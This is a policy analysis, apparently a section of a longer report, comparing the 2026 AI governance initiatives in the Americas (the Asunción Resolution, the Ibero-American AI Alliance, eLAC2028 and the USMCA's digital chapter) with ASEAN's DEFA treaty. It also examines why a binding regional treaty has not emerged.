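Legislators and officials from 35 countries signed the Asunción Resolution on 24 September 2026, at the end of a meeting in Paraguay's Chamber of Deputies, according to La Nación's *Resolución de Asunción* (2026). They urged governments to bring AI into public schools responsibly and to teach pupils about disinformation. They also called for laws based on transparency, digital security and fundamental rights.

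The Americas also have 35 countries, but the match is probably a coincidence. La Nación does not name the countries that took part. One organiser, the Latin American and Caribbean Parliament (Parlatino), has 23 members, not including the United States or Canada. The other, the Global Council for Tolerance and Peace, works with legislators on several continents.

The resolution cannot legally commit the signatory nations to promote such laws, although La Nación writes that it does. Members of a parliament cannot bind their country internationally unless the government authorises them. They can introduce bills at home, and the resolution will have an effect only if they do. A new "Observatory for Peace" will follow up on the promises, but it has no publicly known budget.

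### The Ibero-American AI alliance

The Ibero-American AI Alliance is the closest thing in the Americas to an agreement on AI development, because its purpose is to help countries build AI systems. Ministers from the Ibero-American community launched it in Madrid on 3 November 2026. The community consists of 19 Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries in the Americas plus Spain, Portugal and Andorra. Twenty of the 22 countries backed the alliance, including 17 in the Americas, and their leaders endorsed it at a summit two days later.

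Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026) describes three areas of work. In the first, countries will share data for AI systems that serve the public interest. Each government will decide what it shares and on what conditions, and the countries will not create a single regional database.

The second area is language. Companies train most large models mainly on English text, and the alliance wants systems that work better in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages. Countries will develop a common technical base that each can adapt, drawing on existing projects such as Spain's ALIA, Portugal's AMALIA, Brazil's SoberanIA and the Chilean-led Latam-GPT. A ministry in Guatemala could then build a health service chatbot in K'iche', a Mayan language, by starting from a shared model and adding its own texts.

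The third area is computing power. The alliance will match researchers and public bodies that need computers with institutions that have spare capacity, but it doesn't plan to build new regional infrastructure. This keeps costs down, but the alliance can only share what its members already own, and most of Latin America's computing capacity is in Brazil.

Members will contribute money or help in kind, such as staff or computing time. ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026) reports voluntary contributions of up to €500,000 a year. If that limit applied to each country and all 20 paid the maximum, the alliance would have €10 million a year, compared with roughly $1 billion a year for Brazil's own AI plan. The alliance could therefore pay to collect text and adapt models, but not to train a model that competes with the best American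 or Chinese ones.

The alliance isn't a treaty. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, called it and the accompanying Madrid Declaration "political artefacts", according to La Prensa's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). The declaration sets 13 priorities for safe and ethical AI and calls for gradual, voluntary and flexible cooperation. Countries that backed the alliance in Madrid must still decide whether to join, so membership could be well below 20. In *La cumbre del relanzamiento iberoamericano* (2026), a commentary on the summit, Ruiz Devesa judged the results positive overall but warned that governments have yet to carry out many of the measures.

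### Why did Argentina and Paraguay stay out?

Neither government is known to have explained its refusal, but President Javier Milei's government in Argentina seems to object to regional declarations in general more than to this one's content on AI. Argentina also rejected agreements on student mobility and on care at the Madrid summit, according to Europa Press' *Líderes iberoamericanos rechazan la "coerción" en la región* (2026). At the previous summit, in Ecuador in 2024, it was the only one of the 19 countries present that did not support the final text, according to OnCuba News' *Argentina coloca la nota discordante en el coro iberoamericano de naciones*.

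Paraguay's objection is harder to explain. It seems specific to the AI alliance, since Paraguay did not reject the agreements on students or care. But Paraguay's Chamber of Deputies had hosted the Asunción meeting on AI only six weeks earlier. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, because contributions are voluntary and can be made in kind.

One possible reason is that both governments are close to Washington, and the alliance's main theme is digital sovereignty, which in practice means depending less on foreign, mostly American, technology. But Costa Rica is also close to Washington, and it backed the alliance even though it joined Argentina, Colombia and Paraguay at the same summit in declining to support a paragraph against coercion.

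Both countries have taken part in regional talks on AI before. Colombia's technology ministry, MinTIC (2024), lists them among the 17 countries and territories at a ministerial meeting on AI in Cartagena in August 2024, when Milei was already president. Their refusal in Madrid therefore doesn't rule out future cooperation on AI.

### The São Paulo agenda

The year's last text came from ECLAC, the UN's regional commission, whose digital ministerial conference ended in São Paulo on 2 December. La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026) reports that 24 countries approved the text, eLAC2028, which sets a digital and AI agenda for the next two years.

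The agenda contains 36 objectives on the skills and conditions needed for AI infrastructure and on the technology's economic and social effects, according to 24 Horas. ECLAC will coordinate the work. It cannot penalise governments that ignore the objectives, but it tracks progress, and in São Paulo it presented a report on how countries had done under the previous agenda. No budget for eLAC2028 is publicly known.

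Marco Llinás, who heads ECLAC's division for productive development, said Latin America does not need to take part in every stage of the AI industry. He thinks it could excel at applications for sectors such as farming. He also sees cheap, clean energy as a way to attract data centres, provided that governments keep some control over the data and don't merely supply the land. He wants the region to buy from several technology suppliers and take a common position in international talks on AI.

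This agenda resembles its predecessor, eLAC2026, in form. More than 350 delegates approved eLAC2026 in Santiago in November 2024, also with the aim of developing and using AI, according to Panamá América's *Aprueban Agenda Digital latinoamericana para 'desarrollar y aprovechar' la IA* (2024). A two-year cycle lets governments update their aims as AI changes and replace objectives they have missed with new ones.

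### The United States, Canada and Brazil

Brazil is the most involved of the three. It hosted the São Paulo conference and has taken over the presidency of eLAC2028. It also backed the Ibero-American alliance, although Brazil's president did not attend the Madrid summit. Outside the region, it is a founder of the China-led organisation WAICO. As far as is publicly known, it has not proposed a binding regional treaty on AI.

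The United States and Canada are not known to have joined any of the five initiatives. Most were not open to them, since the roadmap and eLAC2028 are for Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Ibero-American community admits only Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries. The US government prefers arrangements it leads, such as Pax Silica, and trade deals with individual countries. Canada has also made its digital policy commitments in the region mainly through trade agreements.

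### Binding digital trade rules

The strongest digital rules in the Americas are in the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which has been in force since July 2020. Its chapter on digital trade covers several of the same subjects as DEFA:

- **Data flows:** a government may not restrict data transfers for business, unless the restriction serves a legitimate public policy objective and goes no further than necessary.
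- **Location of servers:** a government may not make companies keep their computers in the country as a condition of doing business there. The rule has no public policy exception of its own, unlike the equivalent rule in the CPTPP, the trans-Pacific trade pact.
- **Source code:** a government may not demand a program's source code, or algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of market access. Regulators and courts can still require it for a specific investigation or case.
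- **Customs duties:** governments may not charge them on digital products that companies transmit electronically.

The chapter has no article on AI, but these rules still affect AI companies. A Mexican hospital can send scans to a diagnostic service in Texas, subject to privacy law, and Mexico can't require the service to run on servers in Mexico. If the Mexican regulator suspects that the system misses tumours in some groups of patients, it can demand the code for that investigation, but it would have more trouble demanding the code from every supplier in advance.

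The three governments have also used the USMCA's dispute procedure, whereas ASEAN's members have apparently never used theirs. Each has lost at least one case, over issues such as Canadian dairy quotas, American rules on car parts and Mexican restrictions on genetically modified maize. None of those cases concerned digital trade. The digital chapter is less secure than its wording suggests, because the agreement required a joint review in July 2026 and any member can leave with six months' notice.

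Other countries in the Americas also have binding digital rules. Canada, Chile, Mexico and Peru belong to the CPTPP. The Pacific Alliance, a trade bloc of Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, has rules on data flows and the location of servers. Together with the USMCA, these agreements cover six countries with about 60% of the hemisphere's population. In 2021 Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay signed an electronic commerce agreement on similar subjects within their trade bloc, Mercosur.

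Chile is also a founder of DEPA, so it already has a treaty article on AI, though a weak one.

### The arrangements compared

The table compares DEFA with the five initiatives of 2026 and with the USMCA.

| Arrangement | Members | Binding? | What it says on AI | Funding | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFA | 10 ASEAN countries; Timor-Leste, the 11th, has yet to complete its accession | Yes, once in force | Apparently a promise to cooperate | None known | Probably 13 May 2027 |
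| Santo Domingo roadmap | 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries | No | Five priorities, with an expert group on disinformation and a data standard | No figure published | June 2026 |
| Caribbean framework | None yet | No | Task force recommendations | None yet | Not adopted |
| Asunción Resolution | Legislators and officials from 35 countries | No | Use in schools, transparency, prevention of discrimination | None known | September 2026 |
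| Ibero-American AI Alliance | Open to 22 countries; 20 back it | No | Shared data, language models and computing power | Voluntary, up to €500,000 a year, or in kind | Endorsed November 2026 |
| eLAC2028 | 24 Latin American and Caribbean countries | No | 36 objectives on digital policy and AI | None known | December 2026 |
| USMCA digital chapter | Canada, Mexico, United States | Yes | No article on AI, but protects source code and algorithms | None for AI | July 2020 |

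Like DEFA, the binding agreements in the Americas contain little about AI, and the texts that cover it in most detail are not binding. The Ibero-American alliance would give a researcher who wants to build a language model more practical help than DEFA is likely to. A company that wants a legal right to move its data would be better off with the USMCA.

### Why did ASEAN reach a treaty?

A common-sense explanation is that ASEAN has a permanent secretariat and a trade agenda. Its economic ministers meet regularly, their officials know one another, and the member countries had signed treaties on goods, services, investment and electronic commerce before DEFA. No organisation in the Americas does the same job for all 35 countries. The Organization of American States has a permanent secretariat in Washington but does not negotiate trade agreements.

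Evidence from smaller groups supports the point about trade. Binding digital rules in the Americas come from trade agreements, while meetings of digital ministers have produced declarations and agendas. Trade negotiators routinely exchange concessions, so a government may accept a data rule it dislikes in return for better market access. A digital minister at a conference on ethical AI usually has nothing comparable to offer in exchange.

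A secretariat seems to matter less. ECLAC has a large permanent staff and the Ibero-American community has a permanent secretariat in Madrid, yet both produce soft law. The Pacific Alliance agreed on binding rules without a permanent secretariat, and the USMCA's secretariat only administers disputes. A permanent staff can help by organising meetings and drafting texts, but governments can agree on a treaty without one if they want to.

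A trade agenda is not enough to produce a treaty either, even with support from regional organisations. From 1994 to 2005, every country in the Americas except Cuba took part in talks to create a Free Trade Area of the Americas. Regional organisations provided technical support, and the negotiators had their own administrative secretariat. The talks still collapsed, mainly because the United States and Brazil could not agree on matters such as farm subsidies and intellectual property.

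The difference in economic size between the countries helps explain that failure. The United States accounts for about three quarters of the hemisphere's economic output, while Indonesia, ASEAN's largest economy, accounts for a little over a third of the bloc's. The United States can usually get more from a small country in a bilateral deal than when that country bargains together with its neighbours. Smaller countries also have reason to fear that a hemisphere-wide treaty would mostly follow American preferences.

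Political disagreements have made it difficult to agree on even non-binding texts. The 2024 Ibero-American summit ended without a declaration that all 22 countries supported. In Madrid, the countries agreed on a declaration only by letting governments opt out of individual points. ASEAN's members also have very different political systems, but they generally keep those differences out of trade talks.

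Weak government institutions are a less convincing explanation. At the 2024 digital conference, a senior ECLAC official said low institutional capacity and ineffective governance were among the region's main obstacles to development. These problems can delay a treaty or leave it unenforced. But ASEAN signed DEFA even though its members include countries as poor as Laos and Myanmar, and Chile and Uruguay have stronger institutions than most of ASEAN.

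The 20 countries that back the Ibero-American alliance could not easily turn it into an agreement like DEFA. Two of them, Spain and Portugal, belong to the European Union, which negotiates trade agreements for its members. The Latin American countries would have to negotiate such a treaty without Spain and Portugal, or with the whole EU.
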